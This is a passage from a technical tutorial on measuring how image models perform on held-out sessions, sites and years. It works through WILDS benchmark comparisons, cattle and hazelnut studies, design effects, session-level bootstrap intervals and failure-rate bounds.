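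| Comparison | Training data for the ID score | Test data for the ID score | Same test data as the OOD score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-to-test | test domains | test domains | yes |
| Mixed-to-test | training and test domains | test domains | yes |
| Train-to-train | training domains | training domains | no |
| Average | the usual training set | all groups together | no (the OOD score is for the worst group) |
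| Random split | random part of all the data | another random part | no |

**Test-to-test** is the comparison in the formula. For a fair comparison, developers need about as many labelled training images from the test domains as the original model had from its training domains. None of the ten WILDS datasets has enough, so Koh and colleagues did not use this comparison for the benchmark.

**Mixed-to-test** needs fewer test images. The developers replace some training images with images from the test set, keeping the total the same, and train a second model on the mixture. They then score both models on the remaining test images. The second model's score, which serves as the ID score, may be too low because that model has to fit both kinds of domain. The developers can also see whether a single model can handle both. If it can't, the type of model is probably the problem, and a better training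 method won't help much.

**Train-to-train** takes the least work, because it needs only some held-back images from the training domains and uses the same model for both scores. It doesn't control for difficulty, but this matters less if there are many domains and the developers assigned them to training and test at random, because the two groups should then be about equally hard.

The **average** comparison is for subpopulation shift, where the test groups also occur in training. The ID score is the average over all test examples, and the OOD score is the score on the worst group. This comparison suits data with many small groups, but the worst group may score lowest because it is harder rather than because of the shift.

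**A random split** needs a second model trained on a shuffled version of all the data. Its test images come from a mixture of all the domains, so it doesn't control for difficulty either. If each domain has many images, the split in practice measures performance on seen sessions (see the section on random splits).

Mixed-to-test deliberately puts images from the test sessions into training, which a session-disjoint split is meant to prevent. This is legitimate here because the ID score is supposed to measure performance on sessions seen in training. But near-copies of an image still have to stay together in either training or test, or the measured drop will overstate the effect of the shift.

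To run this comparison on her own split, the agronomist can divide each held-out session into an earlier and a later half, keeping bursts together. She trains one model on the training sessions only and another on the same number of photographs, with some replaced by the earlier halves. She then tests both on the later halves. Swapping the halves and repeating the comparison takes one more training run and lets her test on every held-out photograph. To measure the drop caused by a new farm rather than a new session, she can assign whole sessions from that farm to one half or the other.

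### The wheat benchmark

The wheat data show how much the choice of comparison matters. In the WILDS version, the 18 European training sessions supply 2,943 images for training and 357 each for ID validation and ID testing. The OOD test set has 1,434 images from 21 sessions, 11 in Australia and 10 in North America. Another eight sessions, seven from Asia and one from Sudan, are used for OOD validation.

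The model draws boxes around wheat heads, and a box counts as correct if the area it shares with a labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together. An image's accuracy is $TP/(TP+FN+FP)$, where $TP$ is the number of heads found, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false boxes. Koh and colleagues average this over the images in each session and then over the sessions, so a session with 200 images counts the same as one with 14.

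In the train-to-train comparison, a standard detector from 2015 scored 77.1 on new images from the European sessions and 51.2 on the test sessions, a gap of 25.9 points. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues randomly took half the images of every test session and used them to replace European training images. They then tested on the other half:

| Training data | Accuracy on half of the test images |
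| --- | --- |
| Europe only | 49.6 |
| Europe and the test sessions | 63.3 |

(The published caption for these scores says Africa instead of Australia, evidently by mistake.) On this half, the model trained only on Europe scores 27.5 points below its European score of 77.1. Training on images from the test sessions recovers 13.7 points, so the other 13.8, about half of the apparent drop, need not be due to the shift. Two sessions from Arizona, for example, were hard even for the model trained on images from them, because of strong contrast and heads hidden under leaves.

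The even division is uncertain. Only about a quarter of the mixed training set came from the test sessions, so a model trained entirely on such images might score above 63.3, in which case the shift would account for more than half of the drop. But Koh and colleagues split the sessions image by image, so squares cut from one photograph may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make 63.3 too high. The comparison also uses only half of the test set, about 34 images per session.

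### Tumours, cells and camera traps

Koh and colleagues ran both comparisons on two other image datasets, Camelyon17 and RxRx1, but only the train-to-train comparison on iWildCam, the camera-trap data. Camelyon17 contains the lymph-node patches from five hospitals described earlier. RxRx1 contains microscope images of human cells from 51 experimental batches, and the model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for iWildCam, where it gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

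| Data | Train-to-train: ID | OOD | Gap | Mixed-to-test: ID | OOD | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat | 77.1 | 51.2 | 25.9 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 82.9 | 71.0 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | | | |

For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into training and tested on the other nine. That slide held about 6% of the test patches and made up less than 2% of the new training set, yet it raised accuracy at the test hospital by about 12 points. They conclude that the drop comes from the shift rather than from intrinsically difficult slides. They expect the in-distribution score would be higher still with more slides from the hospital.

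The two ID scores for Camelyon17 also come from different kinds of test patches. The 93.2 is for patches from the same 30 slides that supplied the training patches. Neighbouring patches overlap at the edges, so some of these test patches probably share pixels with training patches. The 82.9 is for patches from slides that were not used in training, from a hospital that supplied a little of the training data. To measure the drop caused by moving to a new hospital, a developer should compare new slides from familiar hospitals with new slides from a new one, because the 22.9-point gap also includes the drop caused by moving to new slides.

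In RxRx1, the train-to-train comparison understates the drop that the shift causes. Koh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test batches having slightly more of the cell type on which the model does best and slightly less of the one on which it does worst. But the shares differ by only about two percentage points, which can explain at most two of the four points between the ID scores, so the test batches may also be easier in some other way. Both ID tests also use a second photograph of a well (a small compartment with one treatment) whose first photograph is in training, so the drop from ID to OOD may partly come from the model having trained on the same wells, not just the same batches.

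Koh and colleagues considered a train-to-train comparison adequate for iWildCam because they had assigned the 323 cameras at random. Even so, the sets differ considerably. Accuracy was 75.7% on the ID test set, which contains familiar cameras on new days, and 71.6% on the 48 new cameras. This 4.1-point gap is smaller than the 6.8-point gap between the ID test and ID validation sets, which come from the same cameras. The 16-point gap appears only in macro-F1, which counts a rare species as much as a common one. They prefer macro-F1 because rare species are often the ones ecologists most need to monitor.

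The gap alone is a poor way to compare training methods. Methods tested on iWildCam include CORAL, which penalises differences between cameras in the model's internal features, and IRM, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way at every camera.

| Training method | ID macro-F1 | OOD macro-F1 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 |
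| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 7.3 |

IRM has the smallest gap but by far the worst scores on both sets. CORAL's gap is 5.3 points smaller than that of standard training, but 3.5 of those points come from a lower ID score. Developers should therefore report both scores.

### An earlier camera-trap test

The WILDS camera-trap split follows an earlier experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, all in a single region so that the animals would be similar across locations. They used nine random cameras to test on new locations and one to validate on them. From the other ten cameras, they used images taken on even days of the month for training and images taken on odd days for testing on seen locations, apart from a small share they kept for validation.

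The researchers alternated days because, when they cut the data at a single date, seasonal changes in vegetation and in the mix of animals made the seen-location test harder. Alternation removes most of that change, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of location. It also makes the seen-location score too optimistic for a project that will use the model on the same cameras next year.

Beery and colleagues trained one network on whole images and another on crops around the animals. The table shows the share of images that each got wrong.

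| Input | Seen locations | New locations | Difference | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 115% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 140% |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the gap in percentage points. But the model still makes more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones, a slightly higher ratio than without cropping. So the background explains part of the difficulty, but it can't be the only thing that changes from one camera to the next. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably explains little.

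### Large pretrained models

These scores come from networks of 2018 to 2021. They show how to measure a gap, but not how large it is for the much larger pretrained models that developers can now start from. Some scores had improved by 2022, when Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* and tested methods that learn from them. The methods clearly succeeded only on the tumour patches and the satellite images, and many did no better than standard training. The labelled sets and the measures stayed the same, so scores from 2021 and later are still comparable.

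A more recent camera-trap result suggests that large pretrained models can still fail badly in new places. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) added a small trainable component called an adapter to CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. After training on camera-trap images from the Serengeti, the model reached 84.77% accuracy on that dataset but 16.17% on the American images that Beery and colleagues had published.

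This drop of 68.6 points is far larger than any of the gaps above, but it can't be attributed to new cameras alone, because the continent, the species and the test images change too. The difficulty of the test images probably doesn't explain much of it, since an older network trained at the same American locations got 81% of the whole images and 92% of the crops right. That comparison is rough because the test images and classes may not match exactly. The drop therefore probably reflects unfamiliar places, unfamiliar species or both. Adding some American images to the training set and testing on the rest, as in mixed-to-test, would show how much of the drop is recoverable.

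The drop was smaller for Qwen3-VL-8B in the power-line study, where macro recall was about 18 points lower on held-out towers than on held-out crops. These two test sets also contain different images, so some of the drop may come from harder towers.

Developers can get a current figure for the drop by running a new model on an old frozen split, but the WILDS images have been public since at least 2021, so the model may have been pretrained on them.

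### Why the WILDS gaps are not typical

Koh and colleagues wanted a benchmark for comparing methods of reducing the drop, so they included only datasets where the drop was large. They also report several datasets that they considered but left out.

One of these was BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in each image. After training on images from New York, accuracy was 87.9% on other images from New York and 86.9% on images from California. In a second test, the researchers trained on a mixture of day and night images. Accuracy was 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on night and twilight images only.

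These are train-to-train comparisons, so they could hide a drop if the California images or the night images happen to be easier. Accuracy is also a lenient measure because it averages over nine yes-or-no questions, and a model can answer many of them correctly by saying that a rare object, such as a motorcycle, is absent. Koh and colleagues note that other researchers did find drops on the same collection when models had to draw boxes around objects or label every pixel. They suspect that noticing a car's tail lights at night is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car.

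Selection can also affect the drop within a dataset. For Camelyon17, the researchers chose as the test hospital the one whose patches looked most different from the others. Accuracy there was 22.9 points below the ID score, while accuracy at the validation hospital was 84.9%, only 8.3 points below. Part of this difference arises because the validation hospital's score was used to decide when to stop training, but the choice of hospital clearly has a large effect on the drop.

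The WILDS gaps measure how much the performance of models trained in the usual way drops under changes that the researchers already knew to be harmful. Their average is therefore not an estimate of the drop from a typical change of site.

### Leakage and change over time in the same cattle data

*BoviShift* (Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah, 2026) presents one of the few datasets that let researchers study leakage and change over time together. The dataset contains 10,610 photographs of 2,657 cattle that Bengal Meat, a Bangladeshi marketplace, listed between 2021 and 2026. Nearly every animal has four photographs, typically from a single session, and no animal appears in more than one year. A standard network predicts an animal's breed, coat colour, weight, age and height from a photograph.

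They tested the network in four ways:

- **Random split.** Images from 2021 to 2024 go into training, validation or test at random. Of the 913 cattle in the test set, 899 also appear in training.
- **New cattle.** The years are the same, but all photographs of one animal stay in one set.
- **2025 cattle.** The model trains on 2021 to 2023, and the researchers use 2024 for validation.
- **2026 cattle.** The model trains on 2021 to 2024, with 2025 for validation, and the researchers ran this test only once.

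The first two columns of scores below are per image, and the others are per animal, after averaging the predictions for its photographs. Scores for breed and colour are macro-F1 (higher is better), and the rest are mean absolute errors (lower is better).

| Attribute | Random split (per image) | New cattle (per image) | New cattle (per animal) | 2025 cattle | 2026 cattle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
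| Breed | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.402 | 0.312 |
| Colour | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.657 |
| Weight (kg) | 35.3 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 38.9 |
| Age (months) | 2.29 | 2.42 | 2.40 | 2.82 | 2.97 |
| Height (inches) | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 2.33 | 1.82 |

The random split makes the model look better at breed, and slightly better at age and weight, but worse at colour and height. Shagor and colleagues therefore decline to give a single "leakage penalty" and call the differences operational rather than causal. They are right, because the two splits test on different animals. The training sets have the same number of images, but the random split's set covers 1,908 cattle and the other's covers 1,347, so they differ in variety as well as in leakage. To isolate the effect of leakage, the researchers would have to fix one test set and vary only whether the training set includes other photographs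 of the same animals, as Ghosh and colleagues did with cervical cells.

The comparison across years has a similar problem. The error for weight nearly doubles in 2025 and falls again in 2026, which does not look like steady decay. The 2025 error also depends heavily on chance, since one of the three training runs had an error of 45.9 kg while the average over the three was 64.4 kg. The 2026 error comes from only one run.

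A simple baseline helps to judge how difficult each year is. The researchers calculated the error of a rule that assigns every animal the average weight of the training cattle. Dividing the model's error by the baseline's shows how much the model adds:

| Test | Model's weight error | Baseline's weight error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New cattle, 2021–2024 | 33.8 kg | 53.2 kg | 0.64 |
| 2025 cattle | 64.4 kg | 61.1 kg | 1.06 |
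| 2026 cattle | 38.9 kg | 64.5 kg | 0.60 |

The model's error was 5 kg higher on the 2026 cattle than on new cattle from the earlier years, but the baseline's error was 11 kg higher. Relative to the baseline, the model did no worse on the 2026 cattle. In 2025 it did worse than the baseline. For age, the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's was 0.87 on the earlier years and about 1 on both later ones, so almost nothing the network had learned about age was still useful.

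A poor baseline can also make a model look better than it should. The 2021 cattle were recorded as about four inches taller on average than those of later years, which Shagor and colleagues attribute to a change in how people measured height. A baseline that predicts the average height of the training cattle is therefore too high for 2025.

With 342 test cattle from 2025, the researchers could estimate the effect of the later year more directly. They could replace some of the older training animals with half of these and test on the other half. If the weight error fell to about 34 kg, the drop in accuracy would mostly be due to the shift. If it stayed near 60 kg, the 2025 animals would probably just be harder to weigh from images.

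### Choosing the settings on a third set of sessions

Developers shouldn't use the test sessions to choose settings such as the learning rate, because the highest score would overstate that setting's accuracy. Suppose the agronomist compares 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 75%, and chance moves each test score independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 80.6% on average.

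Since images from the training sessions are also a poor guide, as the previous section explained, Koh and colleagues chose settings on a third set of domains, with no overlap with either training or test. In Camelyon17, this changed the result considerably:

| Settings chosen on | ID accuracy | Accuracy at the test hospital | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patches from the training hospitals | 98.7 | 65.8 | 32.9 |
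| Patches from a fourth hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |

The data and the type of network are the same in both rows, yet the gap differs by ten points. The published gap of 22.9 also understates the drop, because both scores use the settings that suit a new hospital. With the best settings for each score, the gap would be 98.7 minus 70.3, or 28.4. The choice of settings mattered much less on the other datasets. It raised macro-F1 at new camera traps from 29.8 to 31.0, and it made no difference to the OOD score on three datasets.

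Koh and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on DomainBed, a collection of smaller benchmarks, where choosing settings on familiar domains gave better results on new domains than choosing them on an unfamiliar one. They suggest that this may be because DomainBed has few domains, which can differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs. If the validation domain has little in common with the test domain, a good score on the first is a poor predictor of the score on the second.

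The same limit appears in Camelyon17, where accuracy across ten training runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital and 3.1 at the validation hospital. Some runs did well at both hospitals, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them in advance.

For the 2025 cattle test, Shagor and colleagues used results on the 2024 cattle to decide when to stop training. But 154 of those 385 animals have no recorded weight, and these tend to be larger. The choice therefore favours models that do well on small animals, which may have contributed to the poor weight estimates for 2025.

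The validation sessions should differ from the training sessions in the same way that the test sessions do. For a test on new farms, the validation sessions should come from other new farms. For a test on next year's images, they should come from the most recent period before the test period, as in the cattle study, with the labels checked for gaps first.

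## How much a small number of held-out sessions can show

The agronomist's session-disjoint test set has 200 photographs, but they come from only three sessions. If haze spoiled the light on one of those days, it affected 60 to 80 photographs. In a test of new sessions, each session is one independent observation, so developers who count images instead will trust the score far too much.

### The design effect

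Suppose a test set has $K$ sessions with $m$ images each. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score for a single image, which for a classifier is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two images from the same session, and assume that images from different sessions are uncorrelated. Each session then contributes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of the average score is

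$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar a)=\frac{\sigma^2}{Km}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction is the variance that $Km$ independent images would give. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would produce an equally precise score.

With 20 sessions of 100 images each and a within-session correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1+99\times 0.2=20.8$, so the 2,000 images carry about as much information as 96 independent ones. If the model gets 80% right, treating the images as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points, but accounting for the correlation raises it to about 4.1. This increases the 95% margin of error from about 2 points to about 8.

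The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance in image scores that comes from differences between sessions. For a classifier with an average accuracy of 80%, even a $\rho$ of 0.2 means that session accuracies have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

More images from the same sessions hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed $K/\rho$, which is 100 in this example:

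| Sessions | Images per session | Total images | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 185 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 417 |

A team that can afford to label 2,000 images should spread them over as many sessions as possible. Each additional session requires a trip to a field or an agreement with a hospital, so the cheapest test set is usually not the most informative.

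If sessions differ in size, the formula still works for an average over images when $\sum m_s^2/\sum m_s$ replaces $m$. This value is larger than the ordinary average session size because large sessions count for more. For the agronomist's three sessions of 60, 60 and 80 photographs it is 68, so at the same correlation her 200 photographs are equivalent to about 14 independent ones.

### Four scores that developers can report

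Let session $d$ have $n_d$ images and an average score $A_d$, and let there be $D$ sessions and $N$ images in all. Developers can average over images or over sessions:

$$S_{\text{image}}=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{n_d}{N}A_d,\qquad S_{\text{session}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}A_d.$$

The organisers of the wheat competition switched from the image average to the session average after their first round. The 2020 score was an average over all test images, and David, Serouart and colleagues (2021) explain in *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* that this gave the largest groups, such as the one from Tsukuba, too much influence. For 2021 the organisers adopted the weighted domain accuracy, which gives every session the same weight despite its name. It is $S_{\text{session}}$ with $TP/(TP+FN+FP)$ as the score of each image, as in WILDS.

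Developers can also report the worst session or a low percentile, such as the score that 90% of sessions reach. The table gives all four for the wheat model that Koh and colleagues trained on European images only. It covers the half of the test images for which they published per-session scores.

| Score | Question it answers | Wheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image average | How well will the model do on future images, if they come from sessions in the same proportions as the test images? | 47.9 |
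| Session average | How well will it do, on average, in a new session? | 49.6 |
| 10th percentile of sessions | What score does the model reach in nine sessions out of ten? | 29.0 |
| Worst session | How badly did it do in the hardest session tested? | 16.0 |

The two averages are close only by luck. The session from Saskatoon, Canada, has 100 of the 720 images and the highest score, 77.1, while two sessions from Arizona have 125 images and the lowest scores. Without Saskatoon, the image average falls 4.7 points to 43.2, and the session average falls 1.4 points to 48.2.

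The 10th-percentile score is more useful than the average to a breeder who visits many fields and needs usable counts from each, since the average can hide fields where the model fails. Koh and colleagues use this score for a dataset of product reviews grouped by reviewer. The model's average accuracy was 71.9%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was only 53.8%. For satellite images, they report the worst accuracy among five world regions. For wheat, they report the average because some sessions are harder than others, so the worst session's score might mostly reflect how hard that session is.

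The worst score also depends on how many sessions the test has. If session scores follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 17, the lowest score will average about 30 in a test of five sessions, 18 in a test of 20, and 12 in a test of 50. A team that collects more test sessions will therefore tend to report a lower minimum for the same model. The 10th percentile is less affected by the number of sessions, but it is imprecise when there are few. For the 21 wheat sessions, it is the third-lowest score.

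### The wheat sessions one by one

The 21 test sessions come from five institutions. The model's scores range from 16.0 to 77.1 around the mean of 49.6, with a standard deviation of about 16.8. If the sessions are independent, the standard error of the mean is

$$\frac{16.8}{\sqrt{21}}\approx 3.7.$$

Koh and colleagues report the result as 49.6 (1.9) and explain that the figure in brackets is the standard deviation across three training runs. All three runs were tested on the same 21 sessions, so the figure doesn't measure how much the score would change with 21 other sessions, which is what a grower elsewhere needs to know. A reader who takes 1.9 for the margin of error will think the test is much more precise than it is.

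Even 3.7 is too small for anyone who plans to use the model at a new institution, because sessions from the same institution tend to have similar scores:

| Institution | Sessions | Images | Lowest and highest session | Average of sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Saskatchewan, Canada | 1 | 100 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| CIMMYT (wheat research centre), Mexico | 3 | 104 | 48.0 to 63.3 | 56.5 |
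| Kansas State University, US | 4 | 178 | 48.7 to 53.2 | 50.9 |
| University of Queensland, Australia | 11 | 213 | 29.0 to 76.5 | 50.6 |
| TERRA-REF, Arizona, US | 2 | 125 | 16.0 to 17.9 | 17.0 |

The model's scores on the four Kansas sessions are within five points of one another, although the sessions span two years and three growth stages. Once a developer has tested on one of them, the other three add little information about how the model will do outside Kansas. Scores on the two Arizona sessions differ by only two points.

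The design effect also applies one level up, with sessions in place of images and institutions in place of sessions. Comparing the variation within and between institutions gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 between sessions from the same institution. By the formula for unequal groups, the 21 sessions then give about as much information as five independent ones, and the standard error is about 8 points instead of 3.7. With only five institutions, the estimate of the correlation is very rough, so the true standard error could be noticeably smaller or larger.

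The Queensland sessions are an exception, since their scores vary almost as much as scores across the whole test set. Some of this variation comes from two very small sessions, which have only eight and seven images in this half of the test. Most of these images show no wheat heads, and an empty image scores 100% if the model draws no box and 0% if it draws one. The score for the session of eight images had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the three training runs, compared with 1.4 for Saskatoon. That session's score of 76.5 is the second highest in the test, but it mainly shows that the model seldom draws boxes on bare leaves.

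Developers could avoid such scores by setting a minimum number of images or labelled objects per session. They should set it before they see any results, because afterwards it is tempting to find reasons to exclude low-scoring sessions.

### Resampling whole sessions

A standard error is easy to calculate for an average over sessions, but there is no simple formula for measures such as macro-F1 or mean average precision. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, works for all of them, provided that developers resample sessions and not images. For the wheat test, the procedure is as follows:

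1. Draw 21 sessions at random from the 21, with replacement, so that some sessions occur more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the images of each session drawn, as often as it was drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the scores.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

When developers resample sessions with replacement, one draw may contain Saskatoon three times and neither Arizona session, and the next may contain Arizona four times. The spread of the scores across draws shows how much the result depends on which sessions are in the test. For the wheat session average, this gives an interval of roughly 42.5 to 56.5. The standard $t$ interval is slightly wider, at 41.9 to 57.2. If developers resampled images instead, almost every draw would contain images from all the large sessions, and the interval would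 be much too narrow.

The bootstrap is unreliable with a handful of groups. With five groups, its interval for an average is only about 63% as wide as the textbook one. Resampling the five wheat institutions would be the proper way to allow for their similarity, but it gives only 126 different combinations, and resampling the agronomist's three sessions gives ten. She would do better to report the three scores side by side so readers can see how far apart they are.

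Comparisons between models can be much more precise than the scores themselves, because a session that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Developers should draw the sessions once per round, score both models on them, and calculate the interval from the differences between their scores in each session. In the wheat comparison behind the 13.7-point average drop, Koh and colleagues scored two models on the same images, one trained only on images from Europe and one also trained on images from the test sessions. The second model did better in all 21 sessions, by between 1.2 points in Saskatoon and 31.0 in Arizona. The standard error of the average difference is 1.8 points, treating the sessions as independent. It would have been about 4.6 points if each model had been tested on a different set of 21 sessions.

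The 21 sessions are good evidence that the European model loses accuracy on these continents, but only weak evidence of how accurate it would be in a new field there.

### When every session passes

Some developers care less about the average than about whether the model fails anywhere. They can set a minimum score in advance and count the sessions that miss it. Suppose all of them pass. Let $p$ be the share of future sessions in which the model would fail. The chance that $n$ independent test sessions all pass is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

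$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no failures in 21 sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the session failure rate is 13.3%, or about one session in eight. For a larger number of sessions $n$, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

| Test sessions, all passed | Share of future sessions that could still fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

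The first row can apply even to a test set with many images. In the WILDS version of Camelyon17, the test set has 85,054 tissue patches, all from ten slides at one hospital. Even with a perfect score, the model could still fail at a large share of other hospitals. Koh and colleagues ask researchers who use this dataset to report ten training runs instead of the usual three, because scores vary so much between runs. The extra runs make the estimated score at that hospital more precise, but they don't add any hospitals to the test.

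The wheat model would fail in at least one of the 21 sessions under any useful standard. If a breeder requires a score of at least 40, the model fails in six sessions (29%). The exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 11% to 52%, so the breeder can conclude that failures are common, but not whether they affect about a tenth of sessions or half.

These limits assume that sessions pass or fail independently. If sessions from the same institution tend to pass or fail together, 21 passes from five institutions may give little more evidence than five independent passes, and the limit rises from 13% towards 45%.

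### Which future sessions the figures apply to

The standard errors, intervals and limits on failure also depend on the assumption that the test sessions and future sessions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their scores together would not change the scores' joint distribution. This holds if both are random draws from the same pool.

In WILDS, Koh and colleagues assigned the camera traps to the sets at random, and they describe such groups as roughly interchangeable. The 48 test cameras are therefore a fair sample of the cameras in the collection, but not of cameras in countries or habitats that the collection doesn't cover.

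The wheat sessions are further from the ideal because nobody drew them at random from the world's wheat fields. Research institutes contributed the images they had, and the organisers then divided the sessions by continent. The 2021 inventory has no session from South America, and David and colleagues asked for contributions from there, Africa and South Asia. The interval of 42.5 to 56.5 supports no definite conclusion about a farm in Argentina. Applying it to a farm in Kansas in 2027 requires judging how similar the seasons, cameras and varieties will be to those in the sessions.

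Test sets chosen by hand are harder still to generalise from. Reich, Prangemeier and Koeppl (2023), in *The TYC Dataset for Understanding Instance-Level Semantics and Motions of Cells*, describe 105 labelled microscope images of yeast cells held in tiny traps. Lighting and chip manufacture vary between experiments, so they hand-picked a test set of eight images from experiments that contributed no images to the other sets. The eight images come from at most eight experiments, so a per-cell score would be less precise than their 542 cells and 301 traps suggest. There is also no way to calculate how the choice of images affected the score. Such a set can be used to show that a model fails on new experiments, but not to estimate how often.

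Developers can't check exchangeability from the test scores, but they can make it more plausible by listing the sessions they expect to encounter next season and drawing the test sessions from that list at random. If this is too expensive, they can at least report the location, date, sensor and growth stage of every test session, so that users can judge whether their own sessions resemble any of them. A condition that occurs in none of the test sessions, such as a rare disease, remains untested however narrow the interval is.

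### How much the result depends on the split

A developer who holds out a fifth of the sessions gets one of many possible results, depending on which ones they choose. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the result varies with that choice. The task was to separate healthy hazelnut kernels from defective ones, using X-ray images of 799 kernels. Each scan showed up to eight kernels, and the 799 images come from only 101 scans, which the paper calls acquisition units.

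They randomly split the scans five times into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. On each split they trained and compared 17 methods: seven single models and ten combinations of two models. They used the same random starting point for every training run, so that differences between splits would come from the data and not from chance in training.

The method with the highest mean balanced accuracy, 86.3%, combined a small network trained from scratch with a large pretrained one. Its accuracy ranged from 83.8% to 88.9% across splits. Most of the other methods varied more, and the fourth-best ranged from 79.0% to 91.5%.

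A single split would have been a poor guide to the best method:

| Split | Best method on this split | Its score | Its rank over all five splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | small network with EfficientNet, higher of the two probabilities | 91.9 | 7 |
| 2 | small network alone, trained with focal loss | 88.9 | 15 |
| 3 | small network with frozen Swin, average probability | 83.8 | 1 |
| 4 | four methods tied | 87.3 | 3, 6, 10 and 11 |
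| 5 | small network (focal loss) with frozen Swin, average probability | 89.6 | 2 |

The method that ranked first overall came first on only one of the five splits. A team that had used only the second split would have chosen a method that ranked 15th of 17 overall.

Each test set was small, with about 127 kernels from some 16 scans, and only 20 to 40 of the kernels were healthy. Balanced accuracy gives healthy and defective kernels equal weight, so with 20 healthy kernels, misclassifying one of them lowers the score by 2.5 points. The labels also affected scores, but less than the split did. When experts re-examined some kernels and changed the labels of 15 from defective to healthy, the average over all methods rose by 1.4 points. One method rose from 83.1% to 86.3% and moved from fourth place to first.

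The methods tended to do well or badly on the same splits, so differences within a split are more informative than the averages. On all five splits, the winning combination beat the pretrained network it contains, by 3.5 to 7.2 points. Its lead over the second-best method was 3.2, 0.2, 3.0, 0.0 and −0.7 points. These results are much stronger evidence that the combination improves on the pretrained network alone than that it is the best of the 17 methods. Sportelli and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences among the leading methods. The combination's 86.3% average is probably slightly too high as well, because it is the highest of 17 average test scores.

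The researchers repeated the experiments with a split by kernel, which let kernels from the same scan appear in both the training and test sets. The average score over all methods was 81.5%, compared with 82.8% for the split by scan, so there was no sign that leakage raised the scores. But the typical method's scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across splits, which could easily hide a modest effect of leakage.

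The five splits also show less variation than a buyer of the system would face. All the kernels came from one two-tonne lot, grown in one Georgian orchard in 2024, and one scanner produced all the images. The range of 83.8% to 88.9% therefore applies to new scans of that lot, and the study can't measure how much results would vary across orchards, harvests or scanners.

### One fixed split or a rotating one

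Developers can keep one fixed test set, or they can repeatedly hold out a different group of sessions and train a new model on the rest.

A fixed split lets teams compare results over several years, because everyone tests on the same images. Most of the WILDS datasets have one for this reason. A fixed split also needs only one training run per method, and the organisers can keep the labels private. However, the conclusions depend on which sessions happened to be in the test set, as they did with the hazelnut data, and retraining from a different starting point doesn't reveal this.

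Koh and colleagues rotated the test countries for one dataset, in which a model estimates the wealth of 19,669 African villages from satellite images. The dataset covers only 23 countries, which they considered too few for a single split, so they made five splits, each with a different set of four or five test countries. They calculated the correlation between estimated and actual wealth separately for urban and rural villages and used the lower of the two as the model's score. The score averaged 0.45 across the splits, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They point out that this spread partly reflects how difficult the countries in each split are, so it can make a comparison of two methods look noisier than it is. Comparing the methods within each split, as with the hazelnut data, largely solves this problem.

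If the agronomist holds out each of her four farms in turn, she trains four models and gets a score for every farm instead of just one, all from the same sessions. But farm D has all the rust, so its score will include a disease that was not in that model's training data.

Rotation works best when each group is in the test set exactly once. The hazelnut splits were drawn independently, so some scans were probably in several test sets and about 45 of the 101 were probably in none. Dividing the scans into seven groups and testing on each in turn would have covered them all, but it would have taken two more rounds of training.

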